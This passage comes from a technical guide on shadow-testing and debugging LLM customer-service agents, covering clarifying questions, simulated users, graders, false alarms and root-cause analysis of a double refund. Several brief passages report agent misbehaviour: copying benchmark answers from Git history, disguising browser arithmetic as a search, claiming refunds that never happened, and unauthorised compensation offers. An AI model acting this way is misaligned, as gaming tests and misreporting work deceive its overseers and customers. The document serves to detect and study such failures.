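The rates still don't predict how often such accidents happen in practice. The researchers switched off confirmation, so no human could reject a command before it ran. They also ran every version equally often, and only a quarter of the prompts name the target uniquely. If 98% of the shop's customers say exactly which item they mean, the candidate's overall rate could be much lower, even if its rate on the other 2% is just as high.

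### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asked about everything would rarely refund the wrong mug, but it would delay every customer, and some would give up. Whether to ask depends on the probability p that the agent's best guess is wrong, the loss L from acting on a wrong guess, and the loss c from asking. If the customer's answer will settle the matter, the average loss is p × L from acting and c from asking, so the agent should ask if p × L is greater than c.

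Suppose the candidate has a 30% chance of picking the wrong mug. A wrong refund costs the shop $20 in employee time and goodwill, and a question costs $1 in delay and lost patience. Refunding without asking costs 0.3 × $20 = $6 on average, so the candidate should ask. If the customer has attached a photograph of a blue mug, the chance of error may fall to 2%. Refunding without asking would then cost $0.40 on average, so the candidate should issue the refund.

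The break-even probability is c/L, which is 5% here. It falls to 0.7% if a wrong refund would send $150 to a card the shop can't recover it from. An agent with a fixed rule such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" will therefore ask too often when mistakes are cheap and too rarely when they are expensive. A lookup that costs a cent is worth trying before guessing or asking if it has a reasonable chance of resolving the ambiguity.

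*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) uses this kind of comparison to decide when an agent should ask. In four domains, including flight booking and online shopping, its method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also considers that the user may correct the agent afterwards. If the candidate orders a replacement mug and the customer can cancel the order for the next hour, a mistake may cost only $0.50. With a 30% chance of error, the expected cost of acting is then $0.15, which is less than the $1 cost of asking.

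Finding p is the hard part. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models rate from 0 to 1 how incomplete a request was and ask for clarification if the rating reached 0.5. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48.4% of the incomplete requests, and 93.8% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, it asked on only 10.5% of the incomplete requests, and 26.7% of its questions were justified, which is worse than asking at random because about half of the requests in the test were incomplete.

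A shop can instead estimate p from its own shadow runs. Suppose the candidate guessed in 200 requests where the customer's later messages reveal the right item. If it guessed wrong in 60 of them, p is about 30% for requests of that kind. Something went wrong in most of these conversations, so the estimate may be too high for other requests.

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions and measured how much it helped. One part of the test used 100 tool-use tasks and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks with complete instructions, 47% with shortened instructions, and 78% with shortened instructions when it could ask questions. The 100% is high partly because the researchers chose tasks that several models, including Claude Opus 4.5, could solve.

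They also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. When the prompt described the user as waiting to answer questions, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs and passed 25.6 percentage points more of the checks than in the runs without questions. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and the gain was 16.7 points. The shop can therefore change a sentence in the prompt to adjust how often a candidate asks questions, then measure the gains and losses in a shadow run.

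Another approach is to train a separate model to ask. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model that reads the conversation after each tool call and either writes a question or stays silent. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal. The reward for a question is the rise in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that goal once it has seen the answer, divided by the length of the goal:

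reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / length

The model scores zero if it asks no question. If it already gives the blue mug a probability of 99%, an answer can raise that probability very little, and a distracting exchange can even lower it. If it gives each mug a probability of 50%, a clear answer leads to a much higher score.

The researchers trained the model on retail tasks and tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%.

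The gain is small partly because unclear requests were not the main problem. One of the five agents succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when it received the complete request at the start, compared with 15.4% with the vague one. The reward also measures only how much the model learns from an answer, not what a mistake would cost. A question about a $5 spoon could get the same reward as one about a $500 oven, so the shop would still need to add the comparison of costs.

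### The question that the recorded customer never answered

Replaying a recorded conversation can't show how the customer would have answered a question that only the candidate version asked. Suppose the production version refunded the white mug and the customer replied "Thanks". If the candidate instead asks "Which mug do you mean, the blue one or the white one?", the recording contains no answer.

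The simplest solution is to stop the run when the candidate asks a question and judge only the question. A reviewer or a grader can decide whether the candidate needed the information, whether it could have looked it up, and whether the customer could answer. Nobody has to invent the customer's answer, and the method takes little enough work to use on every run. But it can't show whether the candidate would have refunded the right mug after getting an answer, or asked three more questions first.

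Runs that stop to ask a question also need their own category. If the candidate handles 10,000 replayed requests, clearly fails on 50 and asks a new question in 400, its failure rate is 0.5% if the questions count as successes and 4.5% if they count as failures. If reviewers read 100 of the 400 and judge 60 to be needless, about 240 customers in every 10,000 would receive a needless question. That may be a reason to delay the release, but it is a different problem from issuing 240 wrong refunds.

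AM-Bench also stopped when the agent asked a question, and then estimated how much an answer would have helped. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each such run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task, and left all other runs unchanged. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous. Agents therefore succeeded less often with missing goals than with ambiguous ones when they got no answers, but more often when answers were assumed. This fits an observation by Pu and colleagues that vague references such as "the file" often lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a complete omission may prompt them to ask.

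With a missing constraint, estimated success rose only from 0% to 3.2%. Agents succeeded in about three quarters of runs with full information, so if the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty, they asked in only about 4% of runs. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule if nothing suggests it exists.

The estimate assumes that one question would have recovered all the missing information, and that the agent would then have done as well as if it had started with that information. It also doesn't count any rules the agent broke before asking. Pu and colleagues' results suggest that the estimate is optimistic. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs on the tool-use tasks but solved only 74% of the shortened versions, compared with 100% of the complete ones.

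A simulated user, usually a language model given a description of what the user wants, lets the run continue by replying to the agent, much as a tool simulator responds to its calls. It must not reveal too much. LHAW's simulated user has the deleted facts, answers questions about them, and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. During training, Deng and colleagues' simulated user gives information only if the question is specific and relevant. Otherwise, the model being trained could earn its reward with a vague question such as "Can you tell me more?"

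For replay, the simulated user should also want what the recorded user wanted. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds a simulated user from the recorded session of a person working with a programming agent. It lists what the user wanted to say and under what conditions, then checks those conditions after each turn by the new agent. In the mug conversation, "No, the other mug" should appear only if the candidate refunds the wrong one. The recording can be used to test the simulated user, which is just repeating the script if it still complains after the candidate avoids the mistake.

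The simulated user in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) can also see evidence of what the agent has done, such as the contents of its files, and should accept the agent's claim only if the evidence supports it. At the shop, a simulated customer would need to see whether the $40 had arrived, or it might accept the candidate's false claim that it had issued the refund.

Testing one reply is often not enough, since real customers might say "the blue one", "both" or "never mind". *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the complete state of the run, including the tools, just before the user replies. Testers can then try each reply from the same point without repeating the earlier turns.

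The main weakness of simulated users is that they are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were also more polite than real people and asked more questions. According to the study, they may represent some groups of users better than others.

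This bias is especially misleading in tests of when an agent should ask questions. A polite simulated customer answers a fourth question as patiently as the first, so a candidate that asks too much will appear to succeed. *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes checking for this kind of fault by replacing a good shopping assistant with a bad one and seeing whether the simulated customers become more frustrated and critical, as real ones do. The shop could make the candidate ask three needless questions and see whether any simulated customer gives up.

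Human reviewers are better than a simulated customer at judging whether a question would annoy someone, and they know things about the shop that the simulated customer doesn't. But an employee who reads "Refund the mug" can't tell which mug the customer meant either, unless a later message reveals it. Human review is also slow. At two minutes per question, 400 questions take more than 13 hours, while a sample of 50 takes less than two hours.

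The shop can combine the three methods. It can stop every run at the first new question and count those runs separately. If the recording reveals the customer's answer, a simulated customer can give it so the run can continue. Employees can review a sample of the remaining questions, along with every question where a wrong guess would be expensive.

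## Telling a failure from ordinary variation

A difference between the candidate's trace and the production version's doesn't prove that the candidate failed, since either version may be wrong, or neither. The difference may also not recur, because both versions vary from run to run.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary when they repeat the same task. Six models from 2024 and 2025 ran 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same call. The order in which the models called tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical. The values in the tool calls had a similarity of only 0.69, and the final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. On ambiguous requests, the similarity of the values fell to 0.52.

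An unexpected route can also lead to a better result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by the test's criteria because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The kitchen shop might object if its agent found a loophole in the refund rules, so someone has to decide which kinds of difference count as failures.

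### Running the production version against itself

Twitter's Diffy measures noise by running a second copy of the production version, and the shop can do the same for its agent. How often the two copies disagree is the background disagreement.

Suppose the two copies take different actions on 8% of requests, while the candidate and the production version differ on 11%. In 10,000 requests, that is 800 disagreements compared with 1,100. The increase suggests that something has changed, but these totals don't show which 300 or so requests account for it, or whether the change is for the worse.

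The excess can also be zero when the candidate has changed a lot. Suppose the production version responds to "Refund the mug" by refunding the blue mug in half of its runs and the white one in the other half. Its two copies disagree 50% of the time. A candidate that always refunds the white mug also disagrees with production 50% of the time, so the excess is zero.

Rare failures are hard to detect from the total number of differences. In 100,000 requests, a failure that affects one in 2,000 adds about 50 disagreements. These are hard to notice against a background of 8,000, because chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about 120. Diffy therefore counts each type of difference separately. If the two production copies disagree about the refund amount on only 100 requests, 50 more disagreements about amounts are easy to notice.

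### Repeating single requests

Engineers can find out which requests account for an excess by running each suspicious request many times with both versions, restoring the starting state before each run. On the kettle request, the production version might refund $40 in all 20 runs, while the candidate refunds $100 in 6 of 20. If the versions behaved alike, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. On "Refund the mug", both versions might pick the white mug about half the time. The original difference would then be ordinary variation, though guessing is still a poor way to handle the request.

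The engineers should leave the original runs out of these counts, since they chose the request because those runs differed. If they test 1,000 requests this way, a 2% chance of a false finding on each could produce up to 20 false findings, so they should check any suspicious result with a fresh batch of runs.

Repeated runs show how often something happens, not whether it is wrong. If the candidate overpays once in 1,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that none of 20 repeats will overpay. The original trace still contains a $100 refund for a $40 kettle, so the engineers shouldn't dismiss it just because they couldn't reproduce it.

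*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for repeated tests: pass, fail and inconclusive, the last meaning that more runs are needed. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. In the paper's experiments, sequential testing, which means checking the evidence after each run and stopping once there is enough, reduced the number of runs by 78%.

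Most requests may not need many repeats. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result in all three runs, and eight timing-sensitive tasks accounted for most of the variation. The shop could repeat every request three times and use the remaining runs on those that vary, though three repeats will miss occasional failures.

### Checks from cheapest to dearest

Engineers can't read 100,000 traces, so they start with checks that take very little time and compute, and use more intensive ones only on the runs that need them.

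| Check | A failure it can catch | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and permission rules | A $250 refund without approval | A $100 refund for a $40 kettle |
| Final state | The $100 refund | A correct refund with a false promise of a free toaster |
| Action sequence | A refund issued before looking up the order | The right steps with the wrong mug |
| Grader | The false promise | A detail from six messages earlier that the agent forgot |
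| Human review | Most of these, if a reviewer sees the run | A wrong value that the reviewer has no record to check against |

Engineers can run schema and permission checks on every tool call without relying on the production version. A comparison of final states depends on that version, unless engineers work out the correct state separately. If both versions count the 30 days for a refund from the order date instead of the delivery date, they will refuse the same customers, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. A program that calculates the deadline from the shop's policy would catch it, and an employee who knows the rule might too.

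An agent can also break rules and still reach the correct final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 runs in which GPT-5 got a perfect score on airline-service tasks but a grader had flagged a violation. The analysis confirmed violations in 30 of them, including unauthorised offers of compensation and misstated cancellation rules. Some violations matter much less. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that in 128 of 140 traces, Claude broke the system's protocol by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the shop's customers would probably never notice.

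Comparing action sequences catches missing steps but produces many false alarms. Anthropic found tests that require a fixed series of tool calls too brittle, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks. Inconsistent sequences are more useful as a warning sign. Yagubyan found that agents were correct in 90.2% of runs with highly consistent tool sequences, compared with 61.2% of runs with less consistent ones.

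Yagubyan found no such link for the values in the calls, but many of those values were search phrases or dates in different formats. A wrong amount or order number can matter more. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports that replacing one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, according to a program that checked the calls, the final state and the values in the answer. Three graders voting together found a rise of only 2.5 points. They had a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" but not the actual temperature, so they couldn't tell whether the answer was right. The shop's grader needs the order record for the same reason.

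People make this mistake too. Three annotators used the same references and agreed unanimously on 91 of 100 traces. Their majority verdict differed from the program's in 18 cases. The tool records supported the program in 16 of those and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

### What graders overlook

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares an automated grader with human review on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The grader's pass-or-fail gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that reviewers found in one batch. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The grader was better at spotting problems within a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than problems that depended on earlier messages, such as a drink in the cart that the customer never ordered.

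The grader had noticed many of these problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about carts or order confirmations, but its form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The gate didn't use any of these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The zero was therefore due more to how badly the system was connected than to the grader missing problems. A shop can check for this by planting one obvious failure and tracing whether it reaches the dashboard.

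Graders did poorly at detecting false success, where an agent claims to have finished but the system's records show it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failure above a random success. Guessing scores 0.5, and no grader scored above 0.65 on a customer-service benchmark. Simple classifiers that give more weight to rare words scored 0.83 on new tasks and found four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review. Comparing the agent's claim with the payment record is a better check when the shop has that record.

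A grader's inconsistency can also look like a change in the agent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) graded the same saved runs three times, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for one model and 0.79 for another. Repeating the agents' runs gave similar standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The shop should therefore grade both versions with the same grader and regrade some saved traces.

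### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose the shop shadow-tests 100,000 requests and the candidate fails on 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The grader flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity), but it also flags 1% of correct runs.

- Real failures flagged: 50 × 90% = 45
- Correct runs flagged: 99,950 × 1% = about 1,000

Only about one in 23 flagged runs is a real failure. An employee who spent two minutes on each run would need about 35 hours to read them all.

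A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another grader with access to the payment records confirms 90% of the real failures and only 5% of the false alarms, about 40 failures and 50 false alarms remain, which an employee can read in three hours. However, the two checks together miss about 10 failures, compared with 5 for the first check alone.

This calculation assumes that the second grader makes different mistakes from the first. If the first grader misapplies the rule about gift cards, running it again with the same instructions will produce mostly the same false alarms. If the second run repeats half of them, 500 false alarms remain.

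The shop can also grade fewer runs. Suppose it grades only the 11% of requests on which the two versions differ, and production handled all 50 of the failed requests correctly. The grader will still flag 45 of the failures, but it will wrongly flag only about 110 correct runs. This misses any failure that both versions share, so the shop should also grade a random sample of the matching runs.

In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. In six months, its graders flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second grader did not confirm 94% of the flags. The team then chose a model for each of 21 graders, rewrote their instructions so that only clear failures counted, and ran most of them several times, requiring every run to agree.

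On a set of 2,482 test cases, the share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 48.9% (43 of 88). The graders also caught all 570 severe failures the team had planted, but these were deliberately obvious, and each grader had only 12 to 79 of them. For the grader with 12, a perfect score is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%.

The shop shouldn't copy all of these changes. Under some of MagicSchool's instructions, a single lapse isn't enough, and the problem must dominate the response. That makes sense for dull writing, but one wrong number in an otherwise excellent reply can cost a customer $60.

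False-alarm rates vary greatly between graders. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one grader flagged every clean run, one that looked only at the outcome flagged 33%, and another flagged none. The 95% interval for that last grader still went up to 4%, a rate that would produce 4,000 false alarms in the shop's 100,000 runs.

If a team knows the error rates of its grader, it can estimate the true failure rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from 1978:

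failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the shop's example, this gives (1.045% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.05%, which is correct. But if the shop assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% when it is really 0.9%, the same number of flags would mean a true failure rate of 0.16%, more than three times the shop's estimate. So the correction is of little use for rare failures unless the shop has measured the false-alarm rate very precisely. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction can't recover the true rate if the grader flags nothing, as in the coffee study.

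### Searching for new kinds of failure

The checks so far cover failures that someone has already described. In an open-ended audit, a language model reads traces and reports anything odd. One such audit at OpenAI found "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser for arithmetic and presented this as a search.

A language model may classify a new kind of failure as normal. On a programming benchmark, some agents used `git log` to copy the correct solution from the project's Git history. When Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it labelled the action "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after receiving a report that described the trick.

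Their tool, *Hodoscope* (2026), compares groups of runs and leaves the judgement to a person:

1. A language model summarises each action and leaves out details of the particular task.
2. Another model turns the summaries into numbers, and a program places similar actions close together on a map.
3. The program highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others.
4. A reviewer reads a few actions from each highlighted area.

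With this method, Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw in the benchmark Commit0 that also let agents copy answers from saved history. After the maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three benchmarks, a reviewer using the method read 6 to 23 times fewer actions before reaching the first confirmed problem than with random sampling.

The shop could use the production version and the candidate as its two groups, but the method needs enough similar actions to form a visible cluster. In one of the three tests, `git log` made up 2.0% of the agent's actions, 40 times the rate of a failure that occurs once in 2,000. The method also won't highlight a failure that occurs equally often in both versions.

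In *AURA*, Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026) group failures into categories. Their system at the Walt Disney Company analyses how a streaming service recommends programmes. Graders first judged 96,801 sessions at a cost of $321 and marked 18,901 as bad. Other models then labelled the problems without a preset list, and the team merged the 12 resulting labels into 8 fixed categories. Later runs with fixed categories gave cleaner results than open-ended labelling.

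The system closely examines only the larger categories, such as those with at least about a hundred sessions, but it exempts safety problems from this limit. A shop that copied the rule would discard a group of 45 wrong refunds. It should also exempt any error involving money, and have someone read the runs that fit no category. Unusual traces are also worth reading, such as those with far more steps than normal or a tool sequence the production version has never used.

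### Measuring missed failures

To estimate how many failures the checks miss, engineers can plant known failures among the ordinary runs. For example, they might take 60 correct traces and change the refund from $40 to $100 in the tool call and every later response. If the grader catches 54, its sensitivity on this kind of failure is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 95%. Bhardwaj instead plants faults in the agent by altering its prompt, tools, model or context, and measures how many of the altered agents the tests detect. This also checks whether the test requests can provoke the failure.

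Planted failures cover only what the engineers can imagine, so someone should also read a random sample of unflagged runs. In the shop's example, only five of the roughly 99,000 unflagged runs contain a failure, so a reviewer who reads 500 has a 97.5% chance of finding none. Finding none would rule out failures in more than about 0.6% of unflagged runs, but there could still be nearly 600. The sample can reveal a common problem that the grader doesn't recognise, but it can't confirm a sensitivity of 90% for rare failures.

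### A failure detector that stayed silent

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) describes shadow testing a failure detector that checks the daily digests and analyses written by an agent system. The detector looks for internal errors that the system has turned into believable text, such as an error page that became an article about a "platform crisis". It applies five fixed rules to each text, and if any rule is triggered, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. During the shadow phase, the detector's alarms appeared in a report but did not affect quality scores or alert anyone.

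On the first run, a rule against repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources used legitimately. This false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule that same day, and the detector then ran for 26 days without an alarm. Wu let its alarms count from then on, and it raised none in the remaining 12 days of the study. Wu had committed in advance to reporting precision as undefined if this happened, because precision is the share of alarms that are correct and there were no alarms.

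The 26 days without an alarm are some evidence that the fix worked. If false alarms were equally likely every day, a rate above about one every nine days would be unlikely to produce a run that long. The run doesn't show that the detector can catch real failures, since a detector that never fires would have produced the same record. In separate tests, the detector caught all six known failures and none of four new ones. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no trace in the texts it reads.

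A lack of alarms can also mean that the detector isn't working. Before the switch, Wu found that the setting meant to turn on the alarms never reached the program. On the day of the switch, the program added the detector's verdicts only after it had prepared the scoring, so they could not have affected the scores. A planted failure each day would reveal such faults if it went through the same steps as a real one.

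By 5 October, the detector had gone another 56 days without an alarm. On 18 August, during that period, Wu read a nightly summary and noticed that the system had invented one credibility label and given a social-media source a higher rating than it deserved. None of the five rules could detect either mistake, so Wu added a sixth.

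## Finding the cause and keeping the case as a test

Suppose a final-state check raises an alarm during the shop's shadow run. A customer wrote that the $35 saucepan in order 7302 had arrived dented, and the candidate refunded $70 in the sandbox. The trace has five steps:

1. The candidate looks up the order, which shows one saucepan and no refund.
2. It requests a $35 refund. The payment service pays the money but reports a timeout, as the real service did that day.
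3. It looks up the order again, and the record still shows no refund.
4. It requests another $35 refund, which succeeds.
5. It tells the customer that it has refunded $35.

The second refund was wrong, but the agent had some reason to try again because it saw a timeout and then an order with no refund. The engineers should find out why the record at step 3 was out of date before anyone rewrites the prompt.

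### Reproducing the failure

The engineers first save the trace, the starting state, and the exact versions of the model, prompt and harness. Bhardwaj describes a support agent whose accuracy falls from 93% on Monday to 71% by Wednesday because the provider updated the model without notice. After such a change, the engineers may not be able to reproduce an old failure. Traces can also disappear. By default, Vispute and Kadam's recording software deletes records after 14 days, or once there are more than 50, so engineers have to pin the ones they want to keep.

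Next, the engineers rerun the request from the same starting state. If a failure occurs in 20% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10 reruns is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If it occurs in 2% of attempts, the chance is 18%, and they would need about 150 reruns to reach 95%. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word fragment, doesn't remove the variation. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero got different verdicts on about 15% of tasks.

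Suppose 6 of 30 reruns end in a double refund. In 22 reruns, the candidate passes the case to an employee after the timeout. In the other 8, it looks up the order again, and in 6 of those it then pays again. Reruns that start just after the second lookup should therefore fail about 75% of the time, and four such reruns would have a more than 99% chance of showing the fault at least once.

### Shortening the case

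The customer had pasted in a thread of eight emails, and the engineers want to know whether the failure depends on it. Delta debugging automates the search for the parts of an input that trigger a failure. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) credits Zeller and Hildebrandt with first proposing it. *SkillReducer* (2026) describes an algorithm that splits the input in half, tests whether either half alone still triggers the failure, and keeps discarding pieces until every remaining one is necessary to trigger it.

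Narrowing eight emails to one takes three rounds, with up to two halves to test in each. If the failure occurs in 20% of runs, 15 runs per half would still miss it 3.5% of the time, and the search could take up to 90 runs. If each run starts after the second lookup, four runs per half are enough, so the search takes at most 24 runs.

The test at each round has to check for the same failure. If the engineers cut the email that contains the order number, the candidate may refund a different order, and the run will still fail but for a new reason. *SEDCoT* (2026), a system that translates old COBOL programs, has the same difficulty, because shortening an input while checking only for "fail" can lead to a repair that is too narrow. It first attempts a repair with the full input and shortens it only in the last round. The shop should likewise keep the full thread, since extra text can change a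 language model's behaviour in ways the short version won't show.

### Changing one part at a time

The fault could be in the input, the model, the harness, a tool, the stored state or the shadow environment itself. To test each possibility, the engineers replace one part, keep the rest the same, and run the request another 30 times. With invented results, this might look as follows:

| Suspect | Swap | Double refunds in 30 runs |
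|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 6 |
| Input | A one-line request instead of the email thread | 5 |
| Model | The production version's model | 7 |
| Harness | The production version's harness | 0 |
| Tool | A payment service that confirms the refund promptly | 0 |
| Stored state | The customer's account without the agent's saved notes | 6 |
| Shadow environment | The order service's own test system instead of the sandbox's copy | 6 |

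The differences between 5, 6 and 7 failures in 30 runs can be explained by chance, but if the failure rate were still 20%, 30 runs without a failure would occur only 0.1% of the time.

The shadow environment is worth testing first, because a sandbox that fails to keep a record of payments would produce the same trace. *ReplayRCA* (2026) reruns every recorded action and checks that each response matches the original byte for byte before it changes anything. A match shows only that the run has been restored correctly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) explicitly does not treat a match as evidence that a repair would help.

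The harness swap shows which part to examine but not which line of code. To find the line, the engineers can replace the model with a script that always sends the same calls, a technique termed mocking in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. The script looks up the order, requests a refund and looks up the order again. The second lookup never reaches the order service because the candidate's new harness keeps a copy of each order for five minutes to reduce load. One run is enough to show this, since the script removes the model's variation.

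Without such a test, developers can easily blame the model for a fault in the harness. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the harness ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same output also contained a tool call. In one part of the study, commercial models produced 469 traces with no executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a call that the harness never ran. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its native format for tool calls.

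Two swaps in the table each removed the failure, because it needs both the timeout and the stored copy. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility in such cases using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial test where two steps caused a failure only in combination, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third scored about zero. Shah validated the method on artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is uncertain. The shop also can't tell from an even split which cause to fix. It controls its own harness, but it may have to wait months for the payment provider to fix the timeouts.

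The same approach works for a single step. *DoVer* (2025) tests whether a suspected step caused the failure by keeping the earlier steps, editing the suspected one and rerunning the rest. Here the engineers would edit the record at step 3 to show the $35 refund. They also need a comparison group, because about 25% of reruns from that point will end correctly even if the edit does nothing. *ReplayRCA* uses a placebo for this, replaying the original action at the same point and letting the agent continue afresh.

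### Finding the first error automatically

The first visible mistake in the saucepan case is the second refund at step 4, but the false information arrived at step 3. Shah argues that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked a film at step 16 and reported five films instead of six at step 19. An engineer who started from the wrong total might suspect the agent's arithmetic.

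One method maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then asks a language model to choose the decisive error. It picked the exact step in at best 52.7% of 184 annotated failures in the Who&When benchmark. It reached 80.3% on 300 failures that researchers created by planting an error.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, found a larger gap. They trained a small program on annotated failures to rank the steps of a run by their wording:

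| Failures | Exact step found | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 88.5% | 31.1% |
| Natural failures (TraceElephant) | 27.1% | 8.7% |
| Natural failures (CatchBench) | 37.5% | 11.9% |

The traces with planted errors were also much shorter, averaging about 6 steps against 27 in TraceElephant, so the gap isn't all due to the kind of error. On agent frameworks missing from the training data, the program found the planted error in 49% of runs, no better than always choosing the last step. A team with its own harness can expect results closer to that.

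The scores on natural failures depend on human labels, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes as costly and often ambiguous. In the saucepan case, one annotator might choose step 3 and another step 4. Locating the step automatically still helps an engineer decide what to test first. On CatchBench, the right step was among the program's top three in 78% of cases, and an engineer can test three steps in an afternoon.

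### Fixing the cause and rerunning the case

The engineers change the harness to discard its copy of an order after every refund request, including one that times out. They then rerun the original request, which failed in 6 of 30 runs (20%) before the change. If the change had no effect and the true failure rate is 20%, 15 reruns would still all succeed 3.5% of the time (0.8^15). But 6 failures in 30 runs don't rule out a true rate of 10%. At that rate, 15 reruns would all succeed 21% of the time, and 30 would all succeed 4% of the time.

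Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, automate much of this loop for faulty tool responses. Their tool runs an agent up to three times on the same task:

1. In the clean run, it saves every tool response.
2. In the faulted run, it returns the saved responses but changes exactly one of them.
3. In the third run, it repeats the same fault after the developer has added a fix.

If the agent makes a call that isn't in the saved run, the call goes to the live tool, so a refund agent would need a sandbox. Fixed rules decide whether a run passes. A language model adds labels, such as whether the agent noticed the problem, but these labels don't affect the verdict.

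AgentCheck includes 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, which cover failed tool calls, bad data and security attacks. Among five agents, the best, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 scenarios, and the weakest, based on Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. Every agent did worst on bad data that arrived without an error message. Mazumder and Lia then tried fixes on the weakest agent, with these results out of ten:

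| Fault | No fix | Automatic retry | All fixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retrying worked so well on timeouts partly because AgentCheck changes only one response, so the second attempt gets the real one. In the saucepan case, the first payment had gone through, so an automatic retry would pay the customer a second time.

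The combined fixes did worse on timeouts than retrying alone, so the shop should test its fixes together as well as separately. But with ten scenarios per fault, small differences are unreliable. For example, the same agent without any fix passed 8 of 10 server-error scenarios in the main comparison and 5 of 10 in this one.

When the third run passes the checks that the faulted run failed, AgentCheck reports `fix_confirmed`. Mazumder and Lia caution that this result covers one fault in one scenario and does not certify general robustness. The result also rests on a single rerun. If a failure occurs in 20% of attempts, a useless fix would pass four times out of five.

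### Ignoring the evidence and never having looked

In the saucepan case, the candidate checked the order but received an old copy. Another candidate might not check at all, or might read a correct record and ignore it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. It covers five model configurations on simulated retail and airline customer service, with 1,191 runs that had an injected fault.

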